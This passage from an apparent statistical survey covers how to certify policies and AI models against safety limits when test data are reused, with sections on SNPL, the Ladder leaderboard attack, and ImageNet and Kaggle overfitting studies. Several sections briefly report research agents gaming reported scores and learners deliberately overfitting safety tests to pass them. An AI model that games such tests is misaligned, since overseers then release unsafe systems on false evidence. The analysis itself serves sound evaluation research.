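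If users can weight several criteria as they like, a submission that is unremarkable on one weighting may be the best so far on another, so the tester has to reveal new information more often. Allouah and Duchi prove that once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the number of data points needed grows with √k, the same rate as for answering every query. Reporting only the best results then no longer saves much data.

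Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model tests. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for dividing prompts between two models, then combined the rules that the feedback favoured. One version of the feedback showed a submission's results by task, but only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. With this feedback, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on separate data in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records on a single overall score, the figure was 49%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would cause the same problem.

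## Choosing and certifying a policy on the same data

A candidate policy can fail its safety test even though the runner-up would have passed. The basic Seldonian design cannot correct this within a single run because it tests only one candidate. Some later algorithms test several candidates together. Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) uses the whole data set both to choose a policy and to certify it, adding the kind of noise used in Thresholdout.

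### Testing several candidates at once

Importance sampling estimates are most precise for candidates that resemble the policy that collected the data, so those candidates are the most likely to pass. Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted to approve several policies per round, because collecting data with a variety of safe policies gives other candidates a fairer chance. Their algorithm, Diverse Exploration, trains one candidate on all the training data and the others on random resamples of it. It tests them all on the same trajectories and divides the next round of data collection equally among those that pass.

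Cohen and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to allow for the number of tests. It ranks r candidates by p-value, from smallest to largest. A candidate's p-value is the probability that a candidate that is only just unsafe would get a result at least as good. The candidate ranked i has a limit of iδ/r. The procedure approves the lowest-ranked candidate whose p-value is within its limit, and every candidate ranked above it. With ten candidates and δ at 5%, five candidates with p-values of 2% would all pass, because the limit for fifth place is 2.5%. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.5% from each, so none of the five would pass.

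Like TRUST, the procedure limits the expected share of unsafe policies among those approved. This suits Diverse Exploration, because one bad policy among five affects only a fifth of the next batch. In the gridworld, Diverse Exploration first approved an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 for a version that tested one candidate per round. It succeeded in all 50 runs, while the other version failed in five.

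In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) instead limit the family-wise error for policies that treat everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. Their algorithm uses 20% of the data to pick several promising cutoffs and the other 80% to test them. The errors in the estimated gains are roughly normal and correlated with one another. The algorithm simulates 10,000 sets of these errors to find how many standard errors it must subtract from each estimate for all the lower bounds to hold at once. At 95% confidence, it subtracts 1.64 standard errors for a single candidate, 2.57 for ten candidates with uncorrelated errors, and only about 2.1 for ten whose errors have pairwise correlations of 0.9. Policies with neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their errors are highly correlated and the correction for testing several of them is often small.

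Because the bounds all hold simultaneously, the developer can choose any cutoff that passes. CSPI-MT picks the one with the largest estimated gain on the full data set, including the test data.

In a simulation where no policy was better than the baseline, simply adopting the cutoff with the largest estimated gain was wrong more than 80% of the time. CSPI-MT kept its error rate below the permitted level. In other experiments with a permitted error of 5%, it found an acceptable policy more than twice as often as the 2015 method with Student's t-test on two simulated problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job counselling. A version that tested only one cutoff achieved similar improvements, so much of the benefit came from a more precise estimator. Testing several cutoffs helped most when large groups of people did not respond to the treatment.

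### How SNPL works

Simultaneous bounds become wide when the list of candidates is long and varied. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) first uses the data to shorten the list. The user names a goal to maximise, such as customer retention, and one or more guardrails, which are outcomes that must not become much worse than under the baseline policy.

Let B be the most that changing one record can alter a lower bound, m the maximum length of the shortlist, and ε the privacy level from the definition of differential privacy. SNPL then works as follows:

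1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2Bm/ε to a threshold of zero.
2. For each policy on the list, compute a lower bound on how far it clears each guardrail. Take the smallest of these bounds and add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4Bm/ε.
3. Put the policy on the shortlist if the result exceeds the noisy threshold. Stop when the shortlist contains m policies or the list ends.
4. Compute new bounds for the shortlisted policies, without noise but at a stricter error level.
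5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the best estimated result on the goal. If there is none, return the baseline.

The noise affects only which policies reach the shortlist. A bad policy may make the shortlist by luck, but it must still pass the test in step 4, which uses the same records.

### The corrected error level

Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, explain why records can be used to test a choice that was based partly on them. Suppose an outsider knows the population and the selection method but has not seen the records. If the outsider's guess at the selection has nearly the same probabilities as the selection made using the records, the selection is almost independent of the records. The tester can then treat it as fixed in advance, provided the test is somewhat stricter.

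For SNPL, the stricter error level is

α′ = (α − δ) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2)).

In this formula, α is the permitted error, which earlier formulas called δ, and δ is now a small part of it reserved for unusual data sets. The formula follows from a theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The theorem uses the independence of the records to tighten the earlier limit of e^(εn) on how much likelier an output can make a particular data set. Except with probability δ, the factor is at most

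exp(nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2)).

If a test errs with probability α′ on a shortlist fixed in advance, it therefore errs with probability at most α′ times this factor, plus δ, on the shortlist that SNPL selects. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for α′ gives the formula.

The privacy level ε must shrink as the data set grows, because with a fixed ε, more data would make the test impossibly strict. With α at 5% and ε fixed at 0.1, the best choice of δ gives an α′ of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 records and about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ for 10,000. Cho and colleagues instead set ε = γ/√n for a constant γ. The exponent in the formula for α′ then becomes −γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/δ)/2), which does not depend on n.

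In the running example, n is 1,000 and α is 5%. With γ = 0.1, the value used in the SNPL experiments, ε is 0.0032. The best δ is about 0.0006, which makes the two terms in the exponent 0.005 and 0.201. The corrected level is 0.0494 × exp(−0.206), or 4.0%. A single selected policy could pass with up to 59 harmful records, compared with 61 for a policy fixed in advance.

Keeping the correction this small requires very large noise. For a harm rate on 1,000 records, B is 0.001. The table shows the effect for a shortlist of ten policies. The noise scale is the one used in step 2, in percentage points of harm.

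| γ | Corrected error level | Largest number of harmful records | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 47 | 1,265 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 43 | 253 |
| 1 | 0.49% | 38 | 126 |
| 2 | 0.021% | 26 | 63 |

Harm rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so in the first three rows the noise hides almost all information about which policies are safer. In the last row the noise still overwhelms the differences between policies, and the test is hardly easier to pass than one with a Bonferroni correction for a list of 2,949 policies, which allows 25 harmful records.

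### The text-message study

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a randomised trial at a large technology company, which wanted to choose which users to text in order to increase retention. One guardrail required that retention not fall, and the other allowed the cost of messages to rise by at most 50%. The researchers used most of the trial's roughly 1.2 million records to build a list of 2,949 policies and reserved about 13,000 records for choosing and testing.

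They ran 300 simulations at each of several sample sizes, with a permitted error of 10% and a shortlist of ten, drawing records with replacement from the 13,000. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over the whole list and with data splitting, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records to choose a policy and the rest to test it. The detection rate is the share of runs in which a method returned a policy other than the baseline.

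With bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL had its largest advantage at 8,000 records, where its detection rate was roughly four times the best alternative's and more than 60 percentage points higher. At 12,000 records, SNPL's detection rate was 99.3%, while no other method exceeded 34%, and its average gain in retention was two and a half times the best alternative's. Bonferroni still performed worse than SNPL at 16,000 records.

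Bounds based on a normal approximation needed much less data. At 1,000 records, SNPL's detection rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, a relative increase of 50%. By 4,000 records, Bonferroni achieved a larger average gain because its bounds had become narrow enough for it to choose well from the whole list.

SNPL and Bonferroni returned no unsafe policies at any sample size. Data splitting also made no errors with the exact bounds. With the approximate bounds, its error rate was below 10% when there were more than 500 records. With 500 or fewer, it reached 44% in the worst case, when the method used 75% of the records to choose a policy. That left at most 125 records for the test, too few for the approximation to be reliable.

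The study shows that SNPL can find many more safe policies than these alternatives, but the noisy search probably contributes little to that advantage. With the published settings and outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the noise in step 2 has a scale of about 29 at 12,000 records, while two policies' average outcomes can differ by at most 1. Reducing the noise scale to 0.01 would take about 100 billion records. The shortlist must therefore have been nearly random, and the search would usually have filled it from the first few dozen policies on the list. Cho and colleagues describe SNPL as choosing from "a random subset".

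A more likely explanation is that the list already contained many good policies, since the team had built it from more than a million other records. Correcting for ten policies instead of 2,949 makes the main part of the margin about 28% narrower, as would collecting almost twice as much data. A developer could get the same benefit by drawing ten policies at random and testing them at the full 10% level, with no noise and no correction for selection. The study did not include this comparison.

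A second experiment fits this explanation. On simulated data with 1,000 records and clearer differences between policies, SNPL's detection rate was 19% to 23%, compared with 54% to 63% for Bonferroni. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to settings designed for weak signals and long lists. A nearly random shortlist could also explain it, because it would often miss the policies that could pass.

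### Choosing with less noise

SNPL's noise is so large because it must hide the largest possible effect of any one record. Zrnic and Jordan need to hide only the usual variation between samples, which they estimate with a normal approximation. They reserve part of the permitted error for unusual samples, make the selection stable to within a factor of e^η, and then run the ordinary test at the remaining error times e^(−η).

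Suppose a developer in the running example wants the best of 2,949 policies, and each estimated harm rate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. With η = 4 and half the permitted error reserved, the noise has a scale of about 1.8 points and the final margin is 2.7 points. Under the same approximation, Bonferroni would need no noise, but its margin would be 3.3 points. Adding noise therefore gives a smaller margin in exchange for a less exact choice, though the choice still depends substantially on the policies' measured harm.

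Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, obtain stability by averaging instead. They learn a policy on each of many subsamples, then treat each person with a probability equal to the share of those policies that would treat that person. This reduces the risk that an unusual sample leads to a poor policy, but it doesn't test whether the resulting policy is safe.

Analysts can also choose and certify a policy without making the choice stable. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) compute lower bounds that hold simultaneously for every policy on a fixed list, then select the policy with the highest bound. Because all the bounds hold at once, the selected policy's bound holds too. Like CSPI-MT, the method accounts for correlations, so a long list of similar policies need not make the bounds much wider. The guarantee is approximate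 because it assumes that the estimation errors are close to normal.

Andrews and Chen (2025) prove in *Certified Decisions* that for any rule that returns a decision and a limit on its loss that holds with high probability, some rule that optimises against a confidence set does at least as well. In principle, a developer can therefore consider only rules that optimise against a confidence set. The result does not identify the best confidence set, so the developer still has to find one that suits the problem.

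### Trying again with a new list

SNPL tests many candidate policies in one run, and its guarantee covers only that run. The list of candidates must not depend on the test records. In the text-message study, the team met this condition by building the list from separate records. If a developer built the list from the test records, the corrected error level would not account for that dependence, because it corrects only for choosing among policies already on the list.

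If SNPL returns the baseline, the developer may write a new list. The earlier argument for pass-or-fail feedback applies to whole lists if the developer learns only that nothing passed and stops at the first success, so each of ten runs can use a tenth of the error budget. In the running example, with γ = 0.1 and shortlists of ten, a policy can then pass with up to 37 harmful records.

The limit is lower if the developer also sees each shortlist, because the privacy losses add up. By the tenth run, the total loss has risen from 0.1/√n to 1/√n, and the limit falls to 28 harmful records. A developer who continues after a success learns even more, since the exact bounds in step 4 determine which policy wins. With ten shortlisted policies, each run has 11 possible results, including the baseline, and the tester must count the possible sequences of results as well as the losses from the shortlists.

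If the list of policies never changes, simultaneous bounds are simpler. With a Bonferroni correction over all 2,949 policies, the limit is 25 harmful records. The developer can see every exact score and return to the list any number of times, for example after rejecting a certified policy for being too expensive. The bounds do not cover a policy added after the developer has seen the scores.

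## What years of reuse did to public machine-learning benchmarks

The guarantees for reused data hold for every possible learner, including one that deliberately exploits its feedback. Ordinary researchers may exploit feedback much less. For years they compared image classifiers on the same few public test sets and saw exact scores, yet later checks on new data found little of the overfitting that the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, concludes that overfitting from this reuse was not the main problem. If the same is true of safety tests, the drawbacks of worst-case protection may outweigh its benefits.

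### The leaderboard attack and the Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for test data whose correct labels the organiser keeps secret. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows scores on part of the test data. Scores on the rest, the private part, decide the winner.

A participant can climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. If the labels are yes or no, the attack has three steps:

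1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each label, submit the majority vote of the lists kept.

Each of these lists matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines the small advantages. If the public score is computed on n labels, the final entry's public accuracy after k random submissions exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 labels. With that many labels, a normal approximation gives a public accuracy of about 61% after 1,000 random submissions, but the entry is still right only half the time on other data.

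The Ladder, a proposed remedy, compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight would set a new record even without a margin, so the attacker has few lucky submissions to combine. In the simulation, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

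The proof counts possible histories, as with pass-or-fail feedback. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of η only about 1/η times, so most of a long history consists of repeats. With a suitable margin, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions therefore has little effect on the error, but the method needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) says that an error of 1 percentage point requires about a million records. For ten submissions on 1,000 safety records, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is at most about 30 points, which is too loose to test a 10% limit.

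The Ladder also has weaknesses in practice. A participant who opens a new account for each submission gets a new score every time. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which requires unlimited submissions. The participant builds a model from features that match the hidden labels only by chance.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder could explain why reuse sometimes does little harm, since researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following it. This explanation works less well when benchmarks publish several scores. In one of Allouah and Duchi's attacks, when the attacker saw a single overall score, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on separate data in 56% of trials. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut this rate to 8%. When the attacker saw results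 by task, the same requirement cut the rate only from 93% to 67%.

### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000. The team gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original image sources, following the original labelling instructions. They then ran existing classifiers on the old and new images.

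Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the top classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the 31st fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both kept their ranks.

The drop could have three causes. The first is chance, but with 10,000 images that accounts for only about 1 point either way. Reuse might also have inflated the old scores, or the new images might be harder, despite the team's efforts to match the old ones.

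Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so classifiers that did better on the old images tended to lose less accuracy on the new ones. If reuse were the main cause of the losses, newer classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had more old results to learn from.

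The team also tested how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of human labellers who had selected it as an example of its category. They built three ImageNet test sets, in which this share averaged 73%, 85% and 93%. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first than on the old test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. The classifiers and their history of reuse were the same each time, so the selection of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

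The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because harder images spread out classifiers whose scores were all close to 100%. Recht and colleagues allow for this with a model in which each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer follows a normal curve in the difference between them. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 classifiers in 1st and 31st place both lost 0.45 standard deviations, as they would if the new images were simply harder. On ImageNet, the best classifier lost 0.36 and the much older AlexNet lost 0.31. A small amount of overfitting that grew over the years could explain that difference, but so could a wider spread of difficulty in the new images. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not detect overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

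### A study of 120 Kaggle competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Most of the competitions had split their test data at random, which largely avoided the problem of harder images. Participants saw only the public scores until the end, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest overfitting. Every competition had at least 1,000 submissions, and the largest had about 35,000.

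The team looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In nearly all of them, public and private scores rose together. The average difference was usually within 2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. The best 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was small. In one large competition, their public scores were about 1 point too high.

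Five competitions had larger differences. One had not split its data at random, and the other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a set of about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. The reassuring results from the large competitions may therefore not apply to a developer with 1,000 safety records, a tenth of that minimum.

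### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers tend to submit similar models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing a second, similar classifier adds little to the chance of being misled, as with successive versions of medical software.

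Mania and colleagues calculated how many classifiers, all fixed in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of the true value. The union bound gives about 257,000. Accounting for similarity between the classifiers raises the number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that all the classifiers get the same easy images right and make independent errors on the rest.

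To use such a bound, a tester must know beforehand that future candidates will be similar. Even then, the benefit can be modest. If ten attempts in the running example counted as only two and a half, the limit would rise from 48 harmful records to 55.

It is also harder for an attacker to overfit when each example has many possible labels, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. ImageNet has 1,000 labels. A candidate that chooses between one harmful and one harmless response has only two options, and the √(k/n) attack works in that case.

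Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider how analysts use what they learn. One type of analyst in their theory gradually forgets old results, so that the influence of past results shrinks by a factor of at least λ at every step. For a fixed λ, the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. The amount of data needed is proportional to

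K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ).

K is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when it is 0.9, and about 458 when it is 0.99. A second type relies mostly on early results and gets a similar benefit. Many human researchers may fit these descriptions. But an automated agent that rereads a complete log before each attempt forgets almost nothing, so its λ would be close to 1 and the benefit would largely disappear.

### Language models and automated research agents

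Automated agents can also avoid overfitting. When the agents studied by Bertran and colleagues saw exact validation scores on eight data sets, their results on separate data improved along with their validation scores. The team attributes this to successful strategies being short. They gave a second agent the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The second agent matched or came within 5% of the first agent's validation result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can hold little information about individual validation examples.

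The explanation also passed a test that could have refuted it. When the first agents overfitted to validation examples they had seen, the second agents could not reproduce the inflated results, even with 128 tokens. This check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

Other recent results are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best model settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them. According to Bertran and colleagues, the overfitting was usually mild in the rest, but some searches chose settings worse than the defaults.

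*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with research agents on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle-style tasks. Choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of tasks that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they report. The gap probably overstates the harm, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that scored well on the test by luck.

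*CAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that write engineering simulation software. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.2 on the public cases and 42.0 on the held-out ones. On the 22 tasks where it got full marks on every public case, it averaged 67 on the held-out cases. As with the new ImageNet photographs, the held-out cases differed in kind from the public ones, so the drop does not measure overfitting alone.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Kaggle competitor whose best private score, 0.860, came from a submission with a public score of only 0.844. The competitor's best public scores were 0.852 to 0.856, so choosing by public score would have meant discarding the best model. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

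By 2024, the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had produced about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers acknowledged that this created a real risk of overfitting.

### From average accuracy to a safety limit

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to rank models, whereas a safety test compares one candidate with a fixed limit. A model can keep its rank on new data and still exceed that limit. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the study by Recht and colleagues had an error rate of 6.5% on the old images (95% confidence interval up to 7.0%) and 14.8% on the new ones, yet it fell only from 23rd place to 24th. If each error were a case of harm and the limit were 10%, the classifier would have passed on the old images despite being well over the limit on the new ones. Harder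 images probably caused most of the increase in errors, so a correction for repeated attempts would not have helped.

Even a small bias from reuse can matter, depending on the test. Suppose a candidate's true harm rate is 10%, but overfitting lowers its expected rate on the 1,000 safety records to 9%. Under Hoeffding's bound, it would still pass less than 0.1% of the time. Under Student's t-test, its chance of passing would rise from about 6% to 31%. Developers who use approximate tests to save data therefore have the least protection against slight overfitting.

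Averages can also hide many individual errors, such as Best-of-K's 75 false promotions in the REUSE experiment by Sun and colleagues. Later improvements can make up for such mistakes on an accuracy benchmark, but they cannot undo the harm from an unsafe release.

Another difference is that Kaggle participants had a reason not to overfit the public data, because they wanted to win on the private data. A learner rewarded only for passing a safety test has no such reason. In the medical-software simulation, deliberate overfitting led to bad approvals in 75% of the uncorrected runs.

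The benchmark evidence gives good reason to doubt that ordinary developers need the most demanding protections, such as Thresholdout with as much data as its proof requires. It is a much weaker reason to skip protections that demand little, such as the small correction for a developer who receives only pass-or-fail answers and stops at the first pass.

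## The methods compared on one safety set, and how to combine them

A developer with 1,000 safety records and up to ten attempts must decide how much to learn from each failure. Detailed feedback helps improve the next candidate, but it either widens the margin or uses up records. The table compares the options for a limit of 10% harm. Margins are in percentage points and come from Hoeffding's bound unless the method has its own proof. If the margin is 10 points or more, even a candidate with no harmful records fails.

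| Method | What the learner sees | Permitted error | Margin | New safety records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, confidence sequence | everything | 5% in total, for that candidate only | 4.4 | optional |
| Ten parts of 100 records | every record already used | 5% per attempt | 12.2 | 0 |
| Ten parts of 100 records | every record already used | 5% in total | 16.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 fresh records per attempt | every record already used | 5% in total | 5.1 | 9,000 |
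| Same records, stop at first pass | passes and failures | 5% in total | 5.1 | 0 |
| Same records, continue after a pass | passes and failures | 5% in total | 7.0 | 0 |
| Same records, noisy scores | scores with noise of 15.9 points | 5% in total | 8.0 | 0 |
| Same records, rounded scores | scores to the nearest point | 5% in total | 14.9 | 0 |
| Same records, exact scores | exact scores | 5% in total | 18.1 | 0 |
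| The Ladder | best score so far, rounded | 5% in total | about 30 | 0 |
| Thresholdout, as proved | training scores, corrected when misleading | 5% in total | over 100 | about a million for a margin of 10 |

The rows with noisy, rounded or exact scores assume that the developer stops at the first pass.

Splitting the 1,000 records into ten independent tests leaves too few records for each. Even if each attempt is allowed a 5% chance of error, the margin is 12.2 points, which exceeds the whole limit. With pass-or-fail feedback, every attempt can use all of the records instead.

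### Exact binomial limits

Hoeffding's inequality makes several of these options look worse than they are. If a candidate's true harm rate is 10%, the chance that 1,000 records show no harm is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gap matters most when the tester has to allow for many possible candidates, because each test must then use a very small error level.

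For yes-or-no records, the tester can calculate the binomial probability directly. A candidate passes if, at a true harm rate of 10%, the probability of seeing as few harmful records as it produced, or fewer, is at most the test's error level. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson test. When none of the n records are harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the error level. For 100 clean records, the bound is 3.0% at an error level of 5%, and 5.2% at the 0.5% level needed for ten attempts. Both are below 10%, so the candidate passes, although it fails under Hoeffding's bound.

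The next table gives the largest number of harmful records a candidate can have and still pass under each bound, for a total error of 5%. The last column gives the chance that a candidate fixed in advance, with a true harm rate of 7%, passes the exact test.

| Design | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit | Chance of passing at 7% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on 1,000 records | 61 | 84 | 96% |
| Ten attempts, 100 records each | none can pass | 2 of 100 | 3% |
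| Ten attempts, stop at first pass | 48 | 75 | 75% |
| Ten attempts, continue after a pass | 29 | 64 | 25% |
| Ten attempts, one rounded score after the first failure | 30 | 64 | 25% |
| Ten attempts, noisy scores | 20 | 57 | 6% |
| Ten attempts, rounded scores | none can pass | 25 | almost none |
| Ten attempts, exact scores | none can pass | 13 | almost none |

The third row also applies to a developer who collects 1,000 fresh records for each attempt. In that row, the 7% candidate would pass only 0.3% of the time under Hoeffding's bound. Using the exact bound instead of Hoeffding's therefore matters more here than most of the differences between methods.

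Counting candidates does not work for noisy scores, because the noise can take infinitely many values. The exact limit in that row instead uses the correction for private selection from the SNPL calculation. With the same noise as before, each test runs at a level of about one in a million.

Hoeffding's bound made exact scores useless by the fourth attempt, but with the exact bound a candidate can still pass at the tenth. Suppose the tester gives each attempt a tenth of the error budget and divides that share among the candidates the scores could have led to. A candidate can then pass with up to 75 harmful records at the first attempt, 60 at the second, 49 at the third, 41 at the fourth and 12 at the tenth. These limits assume that the learner sees only the number of harmful records. A list of the failed cases has far too many possible values for the same correction to work.

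*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* uses pass-or-fail feedback partly because existing methods with rounded or noisy scores need "immensely large datasets" for their guarantees. The general proofs do need datasets that large, but with yes-or-no records and only a few attempts, a much smaller set is enough for one or two detailed scores, provided the candidates are well below the limit.

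### A test for new candidates and growing data

When a candidate fails a safety test, the developer often collects more safety records and prepares a new candidate at the same time. A confidence sequence accounts for the additional records, and counting decision histories accounts for the new candidate. The two results can be combined into one test, which is derived below from those results rather than taken from a published system. Usama and Qadir's stricter test for reused audit data rests on similar reasoning.

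Suppose the learner sees only passes and failures and stops at the first pass. Before testing begins, the tester assigns each attempt k an error share δ_k, with the shares summing to at most δ. For the kth candidate, the tester computes a confidence sequence at level δ_k from all the safety records, including those collected before the candidate existed. The tester releases a candidate once its upper bound is below 10%.

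The proof has five steps:

1. Fix everything outside the safety data, including the training data, the learner's random choices and the schedule of attempts. The safety records are still independent draws from the population.
2. Consider the history in which every earlier candidate failed. It determines the candidate for attempt k, so all the possible candidates form a fixed list.
3. Take any unsafe candidate on this list. Its harm on each record, old or new, has the same average and is independent of its harm on the other records. By the result of Howard and colleagues, the probability that its upper bound is ever below its true harm rate is at most δ_k.
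4. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any unsafe candidate on the list is at most the sum of the shares, and so at most δ. Otherwise, no unsafe candidate can pass at any time.
5. The limit holds for every choice made in step 1, so it also holds on average over them.

The history in step 2 is hypothetical. The proof would be invalid if it were restricted to data sets on which the first candidate actually failed, because the old records in those data sets are not a random sample. Sun and colleagues make the same point in their proof. The union bound covers the whole list in advance, so the tester doesn't have to work out how a failure changes the odds.

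If the learner continues after a pass, the tester replaces the list with the full tree. Every history then gets its own share, and the shares of all the histories must add up to at most δ.

### The test in numbers

Usama and Qadir describe a confidence sequence that is easy to apply to yes-or-no records. It spreads the bettor's stake evenly over every possible harm rate. Its formula simplifies to a rule that needs only one binomial probability. With n records, a candidate whose observed harm is below 10% passes when

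Pr(exactly this number of harmful records, if the harm rate is 10%) ≤ δ_k/(n + 1).

With ten equal shares of 0.5%, the limit is 61 harmful records out of 1,000 and 144 out of 2,000. Suppose the first candidate causes harm on 70 of the first 1,000 records and fails. The tester collects another 1,000, and the developer submits a second candidate, which causes harm on 150 of the 2,000 and also fails. The first candidate now has a total of 140 and passes. The tester can release it without using any more of the error budget, because its confidence sequence remains valid as records are added.

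A tester who plans to look at each candidate only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, doesn't need a confidence sequence. The exact binomial test at 0.5% allows 75 harmful records out of 1,000 and 165 out of 2,000. But with this plan, the tester could not go back to the first candidate in the example.

Checking only when the sample has doubled is a compromise. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) builds a confidence sequence this way from exact binomial intervals. If half of a candidate's share goes to the first look, at 1,000 records, and a sixth goes to the second, at 2,000, the limits are 73 and 158, and a third of the share remains for later looks.

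Dividing the error probability δ among all sample sizes is much less efficient. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) and applies Hoeffding's bound. With one candidate and δ = 5%, a one-sided version of this rule would allow only 6 harmful records out of 1,000.

### Keeping the safety data sealed

The combined test depends on two conditions that are easy to break when data keep arriving. First, the new safety records must not help choose candidates. A developer who collects 2,000 cases can randomly assign half to training and half to safety testing, but must keep the safety half out of the search. If the developer reads the new safety records to see what has changed, the candidates no longer form a fixed list.

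Second, the timing of attempts must not reveal anything about the safety data beyond the verdicts. Suppose a tester stops testing a hopeless candidate after 200 records but uses all 1,000 on a promising one. A developer who sees when the verdict arrives learns roughly how close the candidate came to passing. Collecting extra records only after narrow failures also reveals that the candidate came close.

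The simplest solution is to fix the schedule in advance or base it only on outside matters, such as money or staff time. The developer may also choose when to submit, if that choice depends only on the verdicts and information from outside the safety data. Otherwise, the tester has to count timing as feedback. With five possible times for each failure, the tenth attempt has 5⁹, or about two million, possible candidates instead of one.

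### When old records are worth keeping

The alternative is to start an e-process for the new candidate on fresh data alone, which lets the developer study the old records in detail. If a 5% budget is split into ten equal shares, the candidate passes when its wealth reaches 200.

Let N be the number of candidates that the earlier feedback could have led to at this attempt. To use the old records, the tester divides the attempt's share of the error budget among all N, so the candidate must reach a wealth of 200N. In return, it starts on the new records with the wealth it has already earned on the old ones. Keeping the old records therefore pays if

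wealth earned on the old records > N.

The table gives the wealth a bettor earns from 1,000 old records if they correctly guessed the observed harm rate in advance. A bettor who hedges across several guesses earns somewhat less.

| Observed harm on the old records | Wealth earned | Feedback for which the old records still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 million | two exact scores |
| 6% | 28,000 | one exact score |
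| 7% | 251 | one rounded score |
| 8% | 11 | passes and failures only |

For a learner that has seen only failures, N is 1 at every attempt, so using the old records helps whenever they count in the candidate's favour at all. If the learner continues after passes, N doubles at each attempt. A candidate with 7% harm on the old records then benefits from them up to the eighth attempt, when N is 128, but not at the ninth, when N is 256.

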